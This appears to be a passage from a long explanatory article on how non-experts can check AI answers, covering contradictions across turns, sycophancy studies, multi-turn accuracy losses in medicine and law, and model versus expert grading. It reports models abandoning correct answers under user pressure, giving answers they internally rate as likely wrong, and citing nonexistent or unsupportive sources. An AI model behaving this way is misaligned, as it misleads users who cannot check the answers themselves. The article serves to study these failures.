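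Such a contradiction can arise in several ways. The question at turn 1 mentions the aspect ratio, which may lead the model to use finite-wing theory, while the question at turn 4 is about area, which may lead it to use the simpler textbook formula. In a long conversation, the model may also drop a detail or use one that the user has since replaced. Copying an earlier answer avoids a contradiction but can carry an error forward. If the assistant had answered 0.55 at turn 1 and used it again at turn 4, its answers would have been consistent, but the wing would still have been too small.

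### What a contradiction tells a non-expert

In an open correction, the assistant says that an earlier answer was wrong and explains why. The user then knows which statement the assistant now supports and has a reason to check it. In a self-contradiction, the assistant presents both statements as if they were compatible. Some apparent contradictions come from different assumptions. For example, 0.55 is a correct coefficient for a wing of infinite span, but the user can't know that the assistant assumed infinite span unless it says so.

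Tests that only count changes of answer don't distinguish justified changes from inconsistency. *FIGS* (2026) describes 55 scenarios in which a user brings valid new evidence partway through a conversation with GPT-5.6 Luna. An existing measure that counts changes of side recorded at least one change in 25 of the conversations. A second model grader judged that the assistant had responded correctly to the evidence in 14 of those 25. In most of the other 11, the first answer was already right and the evidence gave no reason to change it. *SKG-Eval* (2026) proposes a contradiction detector that separates changes the user has authorised from the model's own inconsistencies.

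A real contradiction shows that at least one statement is wrong. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, then

$$P(A) + P(B) \le 1.$$

A user who thought each of two contradictory statements was 70% likely has to lower at least one estimate. If the user has no reason to prefer either statement, neither can be more than 50% likely, and both may be wrong. The later statement is not necessarily better, as the wing example shows. A contradiction is still a useful warning, because a user can spot it without knowing the field.

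Finding the mistake takes more information. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, study a related problem, in which an assistant misreads what a user wants. For example, a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m.", the assistant looks for flights before 6 p.m., and several turns later the user rejects its proposal. The rejection shows that the assistant misunderstood something but does not identify what. The researchers' method works through the flights the user might want and checks which of the assistant's earlier inferences would have excluded each one. If exactly one inference is wrong, and all flights and all inferences are otherwise equally plausible, the chance that inference $i$ is the wrong one is

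$$\frac{N_i}{N_1 + N_2 + \cdots + N_T},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of flights that fit every inference except $i$. If 12 flights fail only on departure time and 3 fail only on price, the departure time is the mistake with a probability of 80%. When the evidence is less clear, the software asks the user to confirm a detail. In free-form conversations, the method reached the right answer with 46–79% fewer additional turns than the best alternative. However, it relies on a user who knows when they want to fly. A non-expert cannot confirm which of two lift coefficients is right.

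### Asking again, objecting and suggesting an answer

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, describes a 2023 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking models "Are you sure?" made them change their answers and lowered their accuracy. According to *Certainty robustness* (2026), researchers attribute such changes to sycophancy, in which models have learned from training to treat a challenge as a sign of error, even when their first answer was right.

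Tran's own experiment separated the user's attitude from any answer the user supplied. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right (59.5%). Tran then continued the same conversations with different messages:

| User's next message | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
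| Objects, with no alternative | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Objects and states a plausible wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

Asking the model again or agreeing with it changed very little. The request to answer again included an instruction not to change the answer "unless you are sure you were wrong", which discouraged corrections, but a plain "Again, briefly" still fixed only 4 errors and made 12 right answers wrong. After the objection without an alternative, 71 of the model's 119 right answers became wrong and 12 of its 81 wrong answers became right. About six in seven of the changes that affected correctness were for the worse.

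The model often adopted a suggested answer whether or not it was correct. It corrected 70% of its errors when the user simply stated the right answer, and abandoned 65% of its right answers when the user simply stated a wrong one. The model's agreement with a suggestion was therefore almost no evidence that the suggestion was right.

This limits what users can gain by suggesting an answer. If a user's suggestion is right with probability $g$, whether or not the model's first answer was right, the figures in the table imply a final accuracy of

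$$0.83g + 0.215(1-g).$$

This exceeds the model's original 59.5% only if $g$ is above about 62%. A user who is right that often would do about as well by trusting their own answer.

A repeated answer was not much more reliable than a first answer. When asked to answer again, the model repeated 67 of its 81 wrong answers unchanged. Even if it also repeated all 114 answers that stayed right, only 63% of its repeated answers would have been right.

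Tran then tried to repair the 81 errors, which covered 80 different questions because one appeared twice:

- Further requests to answer again had repaired one error by turn 3, two by turn 5 and three by turn 10.
- A fresh chat with the original question repaired none.
- An "I don't know" message that supplied no answer repaired five.
- Supplying the correct answer repaired 75–95%, depending on the wording. A hedged suggestion worked about as well as a firm one.

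The fresh-chat result is weaker evidence than it looks. The model always chose its most likely next token, so it would be expected to give the same answer to the same question in a new chat. Commercial assistants usually choose tokens with some randomness, so their answers can change from one chat to the next.

When offered the option to abstain, the model corrected none of its errors, but it abstained more often on persistent errors (94%) than on answers that had stayed right (62%). These rates imply that about 43 right answers and 5 wrong ones remained, so roughly 90% of the answers it still gave were correct. However, it withheld three-quarters of its answers.

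These results matter most to users who don't know the answer. They can ask again, express doubt or start over, but the message that reliably corrected errors contained information they lack, which an outside source can supply. When Tran added one sentence from a reference document, the models corrected 67–76% of persistent errors if the sentence contained the answer and 2–12% if it didn't. After reading a sentence without the answer, the four models also kept only 30–78% of the answers they had got right. A user who pastes in a passage that is on topic but doesn't settle the question can therefore make a good answer worse.

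Most of the models in the study were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. In repeat experiments with 590 persistent errors from four models, every message that didn't include an answer corrected fewer than 15% of the errors, the limit Tran had set in advance. With a different method of marking, one model reached exactly 15%. All the persistent errors came from short trivia questions, and no message asked the model to reason through its answer again. The results therefore don't show that a leading assistant would fail to correct a wing calculation if asked to work through it a second time.

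Leading models respond to pressure in different ways. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) analysed about 760,000 controlled replies from eleven leading models. When a question had a true answer, one model worked it out again and corrected itself, while another gave up right answers without showing any working. The models that resisted a plain challenge were often not the ones that resisted a user who asserted the opposite. An assistant that stands firm when asked "Are you sure?" may therefore still give in to a confident false claim.

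Huang and Zhang also found that the effect of pressure was several times larger on questions where a model was close to undecided, so a change of answer can be a sign of uncertainty. But even for the models most affected, about half of the total effect came from questions the model had been certain about.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that three models gave in more often when the user expressed a wrong opinion over several rounds instead of once. The test included only questions the models could answer correctly, so lack of knowledge does not explain the result.

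### Confidence as the conversation continues

A change in confidence could help the user decide which of two answers to believe, but different measures of confidence can move in opposite directions. Tran compared them in the conversations where the user objected and supplied a wrong answer. Stated confidence's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.73, while token probability's fell from 0.85 to 0.63. The AUROC of P(True), the measure from Anthropic's 2022 study, stayed at about 0.85.

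P(True) also dropped by 0.85 on average when the model replaced a right answer with the user's wrong one. The model therefore had information that its new answer was probably wrong, but gave it anyway. Someone using an ordinary chat window would see the answer change but not the drop in P(True).

Stated confidence was harder to interpret because a rise or fall does not mean the same thing in every model. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell by 10 points when the user agreed and by 15 points when the user objected and supplied the correct answer, although accuracy rose by 25 points in the second case. In Phi-4, another open model, stated confidence rose after the same kinds of message.

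*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether the confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 changed over five turns when the user did not challenge their answers. After the first answer, the user sent four neutral requests, such as asking for more detail or the reasons behind the answer. Harshavardhan predicted that confidence would rise as each model built on its own statements.

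Claude's confidence fell by 3.2 points on average, mainly because it dropped from about 87% to 78% on open-ended questions. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini's by 0.1, but neither change was statistically significant. On factual and technical questions, all three models' confidence started close to 100% and stayed there.

Each model answered only 15 questions in the five-turn condition, five of each kind. Claude's result had a p-value of 0.029, which is weak evidence when a study tests three models. The calibration figures are even less reliable. A third of the questions had no single correct answer, so it is unclear how to mark the responses. In a control condition with independent chats, Gemini's calibration error fell from 0.327 in the first chat to 0.005 in the second. Nothing carries over between these chats, so the drop suggests a problem with the scoring. The study gives some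 reason to doubt that confidence always grows during a conversation, but it cannot establish how confidence changes in any of the three models.

### Tasks spread over several turns

Laban and colleagues later showed that models also do worse on many kinds of task when users reveal the details gradually. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended this work to newer models and to users who consider changing the task. They gave eight models 414 tasks, once in a single message and once with the same information spread over several, and marked only the final answer. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with a single message to 55.4% with several.

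In another version, the user proposed a change and then rejected it. For example, a user calculating the cost of four bags asks about buying two instead, then decides to keep the original number. The correct answer stays the same, but accuracy fell by a further 8 points on average. The table gives averages for the eight models:

| Kind of task | One message | Several turns | Several turns with a rejected change |
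|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 93.6% | 64.1% | 53.0% |
| Coding | 86.9% | 74.8% | 65.0% |
| Database queries | 91.5% | 38.7% | 31.8% |
| Instructions to software tools | 94.8% | 45.6% | 40.9% |

The additional errors often contained the rejected detail. Chen and colleagues suggest that models confuse what someone has mentioned with what still applies. In this way, an answer can contradict an earlier agreement even when the model has the specialist knowledge it needs. Even two clarifying questions that changed nothing lowered accuracy by 4 points compared with the plain version of the conversation.

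Coding was a partial exception. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored at least 85% on coding in every multi-turn version, and Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in coding agents may have helped. Some other strong models were less consistent. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88% when the task was only spread out but 58% when the user also asked for clarification. Gemini 3.7 Flash dropped from 99% to 44% when the user made a change and kept it.

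The 36-point average may overstate the loss in ordinary use. On database queries, five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% over several turns, even though their abilities differ. On instructions to software tools, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest multi-turn score, although it was the weakest model overall when it received the task in one message. This could mean that the way the researchers divided or marked these tasks held back every model. The losses in mathematics are easier to interpret and still large, at 29 points.

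### Medicine and law

In medicine, a change of diagnosis is often the right response to new information. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, divided 1,035 cases into pieces and revealed them one at a time to 11 models. In one version, the model saw the diagnostic question at the start, with instructions to wait until it had enough information. In the other, the question came last. The table shows accuracy on the 600 cases from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions:

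| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

The question-first figures appear to leave out cases that a model never answered. These were 22% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 1% or less for the other models.

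The models tended to answer too soon. Over 55% of first answers came within two turns, and Med42-v2-70B, a model trained for medicine, almost always answered before seeing any patient details. Laboratory results were especially likely to prompt an early answer. GPT-5 mini gave its first diagnosis at turn 2 in 75% of cases when the results appeared at that turn, compared with 8% when they came last.

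Most of the stronger models recovered from early mistakes as they received more details. GPT-5 mini changed a wrong first diagnosis to a right final one in 20% of the MedQA cases and did the reverse in only 1.7%. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, lost more right diagnoses than it gained. Fang and colleagues call the improvement self-correction, but the models had received new evidence about the patient, so the result does not show that they would find an error in an unchanged case. In practice, a patient who ends the conversation after the first answer may be left with a wrong diagnosis that the model would have corrected.

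Suggestions that arrive over several turns can have the opposite effect. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions, presenting the possible answers in stages. A good model should keep a right answer when a wrong option appears, and switch when the right option appears. Staged presentation reduced accuracy, and the ability to abstain when given wrong suggestions, by up to 30% on average and by 65% in some models.

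Results from one subject may not carry over to another. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), pressure over several turns more than doubled the odds of sycophantic reasoning about pathology images but lowered them for the other image sets. A test using only everyday pictures would have missed the increase for pathology images.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) covered law, medical guidelines, scientific research and coding. Each conversation had three turns, and another model wrote the follow-up questions. Outside coding, the assistant had to cite a source for each factual claim, and a model grader checked whether the source existed and supported the claim. A true claim with a bad citation therefore counted as an error.

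Without web search, the models failed this check on 34–77% of claims about legal cases and 73–96% of claims about medical guidelines. Search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate from 45% to 33% on legal cases and from 86% to 29% on medical guidelines. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may well be lower.

Errors became more common in later turns in the three fields that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Fan and colleagues conclude that models build on their own mistakes. The follow-up questions may also have asked for more obscure details, which would raise the error rate even if models didn't repeat earlier errors. In coding, errors became less common because the conversations usually moved from a broad request to a narrow problem, such as fixing one function.

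The repeated references show why consistency can mislead. A user who sees the same court case cited at turns 1 and 3 may take the second citation as confirmation, although the model may only have copied the first. The user needs to open the source and check that it supports the claim, not just that it exists. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search cited a wrong or missing source for 7% of its claims, but for 30% the source did not support what the model had written.

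### Whether model graders find contradictions

A user could also ask another model to check the whole conversation for contradictions. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model graders on pairs of conversations about machine learning, biomedicine and finance. One conversation in each pair had a single flaw in one turn. The seven types of flaw included self-contradiction, in which a later turn conflicts with an earlier correct claim, for instance by changing a qualifier. A grader passed only if it chose the better conversation, found the flawed turn and named the type of flaw.

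The researchers rated graders and conversation pairs on one scale, as in chess. A grader with rating $R_g$ passes on a pair with rating $R_p$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_p - R_g)/400}}.$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating (1,959) and the small model gpt-oss-20b had the lowest (762). On a pair rated 1,200, the formula gives Gemini a 99% chance of passing and gpt-oss-20b a 7% chance. Invented answers and unnecessary refusals were the easiest flaws to identify. Failures to ask for clarification and badly organised answers were the hardest, and self-contradictions were in between.

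These figures probably overstate how useful the graders would be to ordinary users. The graders knew that one conversation had a flaw and could compare it with a sound one on the same material, whereas a user has only one conversation and does not know whether it contains a contradiction. The graders' rankings also depended on which model had generated the conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it had generated but seventh on a set generated by Claude Opus 4.7.

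Graders can also notice a problem without reporting it usefully. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automatic quality check on their company's food-ordering assistant. In one set of conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the check caught two of them. It did worst on problems that involved several turns, such as an order that no longer matched what the customer had chosen.

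The grader had often detected these problems. In 220 later conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty orders or confirmations, but it filed 113 of them under "brand voice". Its form had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the final pass-or-fail decision did not use those scores. The result comes from one company's system, and better instructions might have changed it. A user who asks a model whether a conversation is "clear and helpful" runs a similar risk. Asking the model to list every figure that changes between turns gives it a place to report the shift from 0.41 to 0.55, though someone still has to check which figure is right.

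## How expert checks compare with grading by models

A non-expert with two different lift coefficients for the same wing can ask an engineer or another model which is right. The model replies in seconds and costs very little, which is why many of the tests described so far used model graders. How well a model grader can stand in for an expert depends largely on the information it is given.

Suppose a grader has to grade an answer of 0.55 to a question about a wing's lift. If it sees only the question and the answer, it has to recall that lift depends on the wing's aspect ratio. An expert's rubric, or list of criteria, might include the line "allows for the limited span of the wing", so the grader would know what to look for. If it has the reference answer, 0.41, it only has to compare two numbers.

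### What an expert check consists of

In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) describe an unusually thorough expert check. For their test, 47 professionals wrote 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, based on cases they had worked on. Six models answered each question, and the graders saw the answers in random order without the models' names. This blind grading keeps a grader's opinion of the company behind a model from affecting the marks.

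Two experts graded every answer independently, in three ways:

- marks from 1 to 5 for knowledge of the field, fit with local rules, reasoning, communication and practicality
- a checklist of 5 to 10 points that the question's author expected in a good answer, each marked as hit, partial or missed
- a ranking of all the answers from best to worst.

Settling the mark when two experts disagree is called adjudication. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) had two experts label the sources that models cite in answers about the news, and a senior expert decided the cases on which they differed. A larger group discussed deeper disagreements and voted if necessary. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that giving each source a single label removes ambiguity that may be meaningful, since a label that barely won a vote looks the same as a unanimous one.

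### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict, but this can be high by chance. Suppose two experts each reject 10 of 100 answers, and only 2 of the rejected answers are the same. They agree on 84 answers, the 2 that both reject and the 82 that both accept. If they had picked their 10 rejections at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

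$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.11, close to the 0 that pure chance would give. If each expert had rejected half of the answers and they still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68.

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with more than two graders and with missing marks. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Goldfarb and colleagues set 0.67 as the minimum for a usable standard. Their experts reached 0.83 when they sorted sources into types and 0.72 when they judged whether an answer was politically neutral, but only 0.65 when they judged which way an answer leaned.

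To compare rankings, Arnal and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is the share of answer pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between two experts was 0.34 for their rankings, 0.35 for rankings derived from their marks and 0.43 for rankings derived from the checklist. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.34 means that the experts agreed on the order of 67% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The experts agreed somewhat more when they used a specific checklist, but they still often disagreed.

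Disagreement among experts also limits how well any grader can match them. Suppose each expert independently gives the verdict that a large panel would settle on with probability $q$. A grader that always gave the panel's verdict would agree with a single expert in a share $q$ of cases, while two experts would agree with each other in a share

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

Suppose experts grade answers as right or wrong, and each independently gives the most common verdict with probability $q$. A model that always gives that verdict agrees with an expert $q$ of the time, while two experts agree with each other $q^2 + (1-q)^2$ of the time. If $q$ is 0.9, these shares are 90% and 82%. A model grader can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with one another without knowing more than they do, because its verdicts vary less than theirs. The highest agreement a model can reach also depends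 on how consistent the experts are, so 80% is close to the limit in a field where experts often disagree and poor in one where they rarely do.

### Grading without an expert's help

Early results for unaided model graders in specialist fields were discouraging. In a study of dietetics and mental health by Szymanski and colleagues, which first appeared in 2024, model graders agreed with experts only about two-thirds of the time. Guessing which of two answers is better would give 50% agreement.

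More capable models do not necessarily solve the problem. Goldfarb and colleagues compared three automatic judges of source quality. Two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, each built a judge from a short task description and example answers, without expert labels. They wrote their own rubrics, looked at the results and revised the rubrics once. The third judge also used Claude Code, but it followed standards that the researchers had drawn up from expert interviews and tuned on about 230 expert-labelled sources. The table shows how closely each judge matched the experts. Spearman's ρ compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical.

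| Measure | Expert-guided | Codex alone | Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (ρ) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Detecting bad sources (κ) | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Ranking of whole answers (ρ) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Average error in an answer's score (out of 100) | 12.8 | 27.6 | 28.9 |

Without guidance, the judge built by Claude Code was barely better than chance at finding the sources that experts considered bad. This was partly because the experts counted a source as bad if it was commercial, informal, state-controlled or covering a topic outside its main field, and the unguided judge wasn't given these criteria. The comparison therefore shows that telling a grader what experts look for helps, but not that the models couldn't apply the same standards.

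Even the guided judge was much better at ranking single sources than whole answers. An answer's score combines all its citations, so scores probably differ less between answers than between sources, and small errors can change how the answers rank. Most of the researchers work for Forum AI, the company that developed the method, and they tested it only on news.

The wording of the instructions can also change an unaided grader's verdicts. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise weak research proposals. The older open model Llama 3.3 70B approved every proposal that experts considered sound, but flagged only 5.4% of those they considered weak. With a stricter prompt, it flagged 55.6% of the weak proposals and still approved 74.4% of the sound ones. The stricter prompt made the model better at telling weak proposals from sound ones, as well as harsher. Flagging 55.6% of all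 proposals at random would have approved only 44.4% of the sound ones.

Model graders do better in a study of legal education, where the experts gave preferences instead of marking answers right or wrong. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) describes how 16 professors compared short answers to 40 questions about contract law. The professors wrote some of the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM wrote the rest. In 2,918 blind comparisons, the professors chose the answer they would rather give a student. They preferred the model's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time.

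The researchers then tested the open model Llama 4 Maverick as a judge. It matched the majority of the professors about as reliably as the professor who agreed with that majority most often. They used it to rank nine more systems, which would have taken the professors many more hours.

This is good evidence that a model can predict what law professors prefer, but weaker evidence that it can find legal errors. The professors themselves agreed on about 77% of repeated comparisons for questions of policy, 68% for questions about cases and statutes, and 65% for hypothetical cases and legal doctrine. If each professor had picked Gemini's answer 74% of the time regardless of what it contained, two of them would still have agreed in

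$$0.74^2 + 0.26^2 = 0.62$$

of the comparisons. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors share a professional standard. By this rough calculation, that standard is clearly visible in policy questions but adds little to agreement on hypothetical cases. Longer answers also tended to win, and since model judges usually favour length as well, some of the agreement may come from a shared taste for detail.

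### Grading with an expert's rubric

An expert has to write a rubric only once, and a model can then apply it to any number of answers. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of using models to apply rubrics in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study for RAND, a US research organisation. Their four tests covered persuasive essays, laboratory techniques in biology, work with DNA, and attempts to make models produce harmful content. Experts had already graded the answers, so the researchers could measure how far each model's marks were from the experts' marks.

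The simplest method, giving the model the whole rubric in one prompt, worked best. It reduced the model's average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with basic model graders. Splitting the rubric into many smaller criteria did consistently worse. So did having software rewrite the instructions, which often fitted them too closely to artificial practice examples. A list of separate items sometimes helped smaller models.

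The best grader also matched or beat a small group of non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. That makes it a good replacement for non-experts, but doesn't show that it can replace a biologist. Dev and colleagues advise anyone who builds such a grader to compare it with experts in the field before using it.

Arnal and colleagues made a direct comparison with experts. They gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the same marking scheme and checklists as their human graders. Because it was not one of the six models that had written the answers, it could not favour its own work. The table compares the average results:

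| Model | Mark out of 5: experts | Mark out of 5: grader | Checklist: experts | Checklist: grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

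The grader ranked the six models in the same order as the experts did, but it exaggerated the differences. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.1 marks according to the experts and 1.8 according to the grader. The grader also gave every model fewer checklist points than the experts did.

On individual questions, the grader agreed with a single expert more closely (tau of 0.47 to 0.51) than two experts agreed with each other (0.34 to 0.43). This may be because the grader was more consistent than individual experts, as in the calculation above. Arnal and colleagues instead consider it an artefact of the exaggerated marks, but tau depends only on the order of the answers, and exaggerating the marks does not change that order.

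The grader may also have responded to general differences between the models. A grader that put Claude Fable 5 first and Mistral Large last on every question would often agree with the experts, because that order is usually right. But it could not identify the questions on which Fable's answer was poor. The average order is enough for a company choosing a model, but not for a person who needs to know whether a particular answer is good.

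### Judging research proposals

A rubric helps less when experts cannot put their reasons into clear criteria. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Nobody knows in advance which proposals will produce useful results, so the researchers used experts' preferences as the standard.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each. Afterwards they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

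Baig and colleagues measured agreement with the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion. The table shows how often they preferred the same one of two proposals:

| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before the discussion, the researchers agreed barely more often than if they had flipped coins. Discussion did not improve this overall, but the judgments that researchers still held with strong confidence afterwards, only 65 of 353, were clearly better than chance. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

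For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence judgments in which the two scores differed by at least 2 points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these judgments 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of the pairs. Most of the others scored within the range that guessing could produce on 92 pairs, about 40% to 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

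The models had the same rubric as the researchers, and most did better with it than without it. Example judgments by the experts helped only some models. When the models explained their choices, they often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

Two other weaknesses contributed to the low scores. Changing the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite the rubric's instruction not to focus on this. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same question.

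*TASTE* measures agreement with a small group of researchers who had little time. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model with a low score therefore predicts these researchers' preferences poorly, but its choices would not necessarily lead to worse research.

### Grading against a reference answer

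A grader with a reference answer doesn't need to solve the problem, and model graders become much more accurate when they have one. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model graders on short factual questions. Most of the published scores were above 95% when the references were correct.

The researchers then replaced the references with wrong answers and told the graders to mark by the reference they were given. For example, if the reference to a question about a goalkeeper was "Gianluigi Buffon", they replaced it with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or with an unrelated person. Each grader then marked one answer that matched the new reference and one that matched the old one. The table shows how often it followed the reference on school science questions when the replacement was an unrelated answer:

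| Grader | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

A grader that rejected every answer would score 50% with the replacement references, since half of the answers match them. One that ignored the references and marked from its own knowledge would score 0%. The graders' most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the replacement reference. Scores barely dropped when the replacement agreed with the grader's own answer, so the graders could do the task but relied on their own knowledge over the reference.

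Larger models were not consistently better at following the reference, and neither detailed instructions nor worked examples solved the problem. But this weakness is much smaller in some newer models: GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets.

Ignoring an absurd reference can be sensible, and many of the replacements were absurd. Ignoring the reference matters more when a field's accepted answer has changed. If a new guideline lowers the recommended dose of a drug, a grader that learned the old dose may reject an up-to-date answer even when given the new guideline. Even if a grader follows the reference perfectly, it may confirm only the final number, and as the hypersonics test showed, a correct conclusion can rest on the wrong theory.

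### The cost of expert checks

Expert checks of long answers take a great deal of time. In *EuroExec*, one expert needed about five hours to grade the six answers to a single question, or 50 minutes per answer. With two experts and 413 questions, this comes to

$$413 \times 2 \times 5 = 4{,}130\ \text{hours},$$

which is about two years of full-time work for one person. Arnal and colleagues found that 100 questions would have been enough to separate each model from the next in the ranking, so a study that only compares models can be much smaller. A user who wants to know whether one particular answer is right cannot save time in this way.

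The cost also makes expert checks hard to repeat. By the time a new model comes out, the original experts may no longer be available, and a different group would give somewhat different marks. A model grader can mark the new model's answers immediately, provided the grader's developers keep the same version.

*EuroExec* directly compares models with professionals. For 33 of the questions, the experts who wrote them also wrote answers, which other experts graded blind. These answers met the researchers' standard 92% of the time, while the best model met it on 57% of all the questions. However, the comparison favours the question writers, because they had also written the checklists for these questions. The researchers also had them revise each question until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of its checklist, which removed questions that models find easy.

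### Errors by experts

Experts make mistakes both when they write answers and when they grade them. In the law study by Salinas and colleagues, professors could flag any answer that might mislead a student or hinder learning. They flagged 12% of their colleagues' answers and 3.5% of the models'. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so a single expert's answer is not always a safe reference.

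Seeing a model's scores can influence the scores an expert gives. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied this in *EduPanel* with 12 people who had teaching experience. They scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and then saw a model grader's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the model's scores by at least 2 points on a 5-point scale. The participants knew that the model could be wrong, but not that the researchers had introduced errors.

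The raters could often tell the unaltered, accurate scores from the 26 planted errors. Their agreement ratings separated the two with an AUROC of 0.77, which is well short of perfect even though the errors were fairly easy to check. The researchers had left out errors that required knowledge from outside the video, which are the ones that most need an expert.

On scores the researchers had not altered, the model's comments reduced participants' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. This improvement may be partly circular, because the person who set the correct scores had also read the model's comments. Participants who moved towards the model could therefore appear more accurate even if the model was wrong. The model's average error was 0.85 points and the typical expert's was 0.87 when both were measured against a consensus of the experts' first scores, which the model had not influenced.

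When a model is very accurate, the reference answers can contain more errors than the model's answers. Suppose a model gets 49 of 50 physics calculations right, but the expert's own solutions to three of those 49 contain mistakes. A grader who relies on the expert's solutions will mark four of the model's answers wrong, even though three of them are right.

A short calculation shows why this becomes more common as models improve. Suppose a model is right on a share $a$ of questions, and the expert's verdict is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, whether the answer is right or wrong. Among the answers that the expert marks as wrong, the share that are actually right is

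$$\frac{ae}{ae + (1-a)(1-e)}.$$

With an expert who makes mistakes in 5% of verdicts, the results are as follows:

| Model's true accuracy | Accuracy according to the expert | Answers marked wrong that are actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.0% | 11% |
| 90% | 86.0% | 32% |
| 98% | 93.2% | 72% |

These mistakes also distort tests of self-assessment. If the model in the last row stated 98% confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the expert's marks would make it look overconfident by about 5 percentage points. A strong model's highest-confidence "errors" are therefore worth rechecking, which takes far less time than grading every answer twice. The model's working may also show the expert where the reference is wrong.

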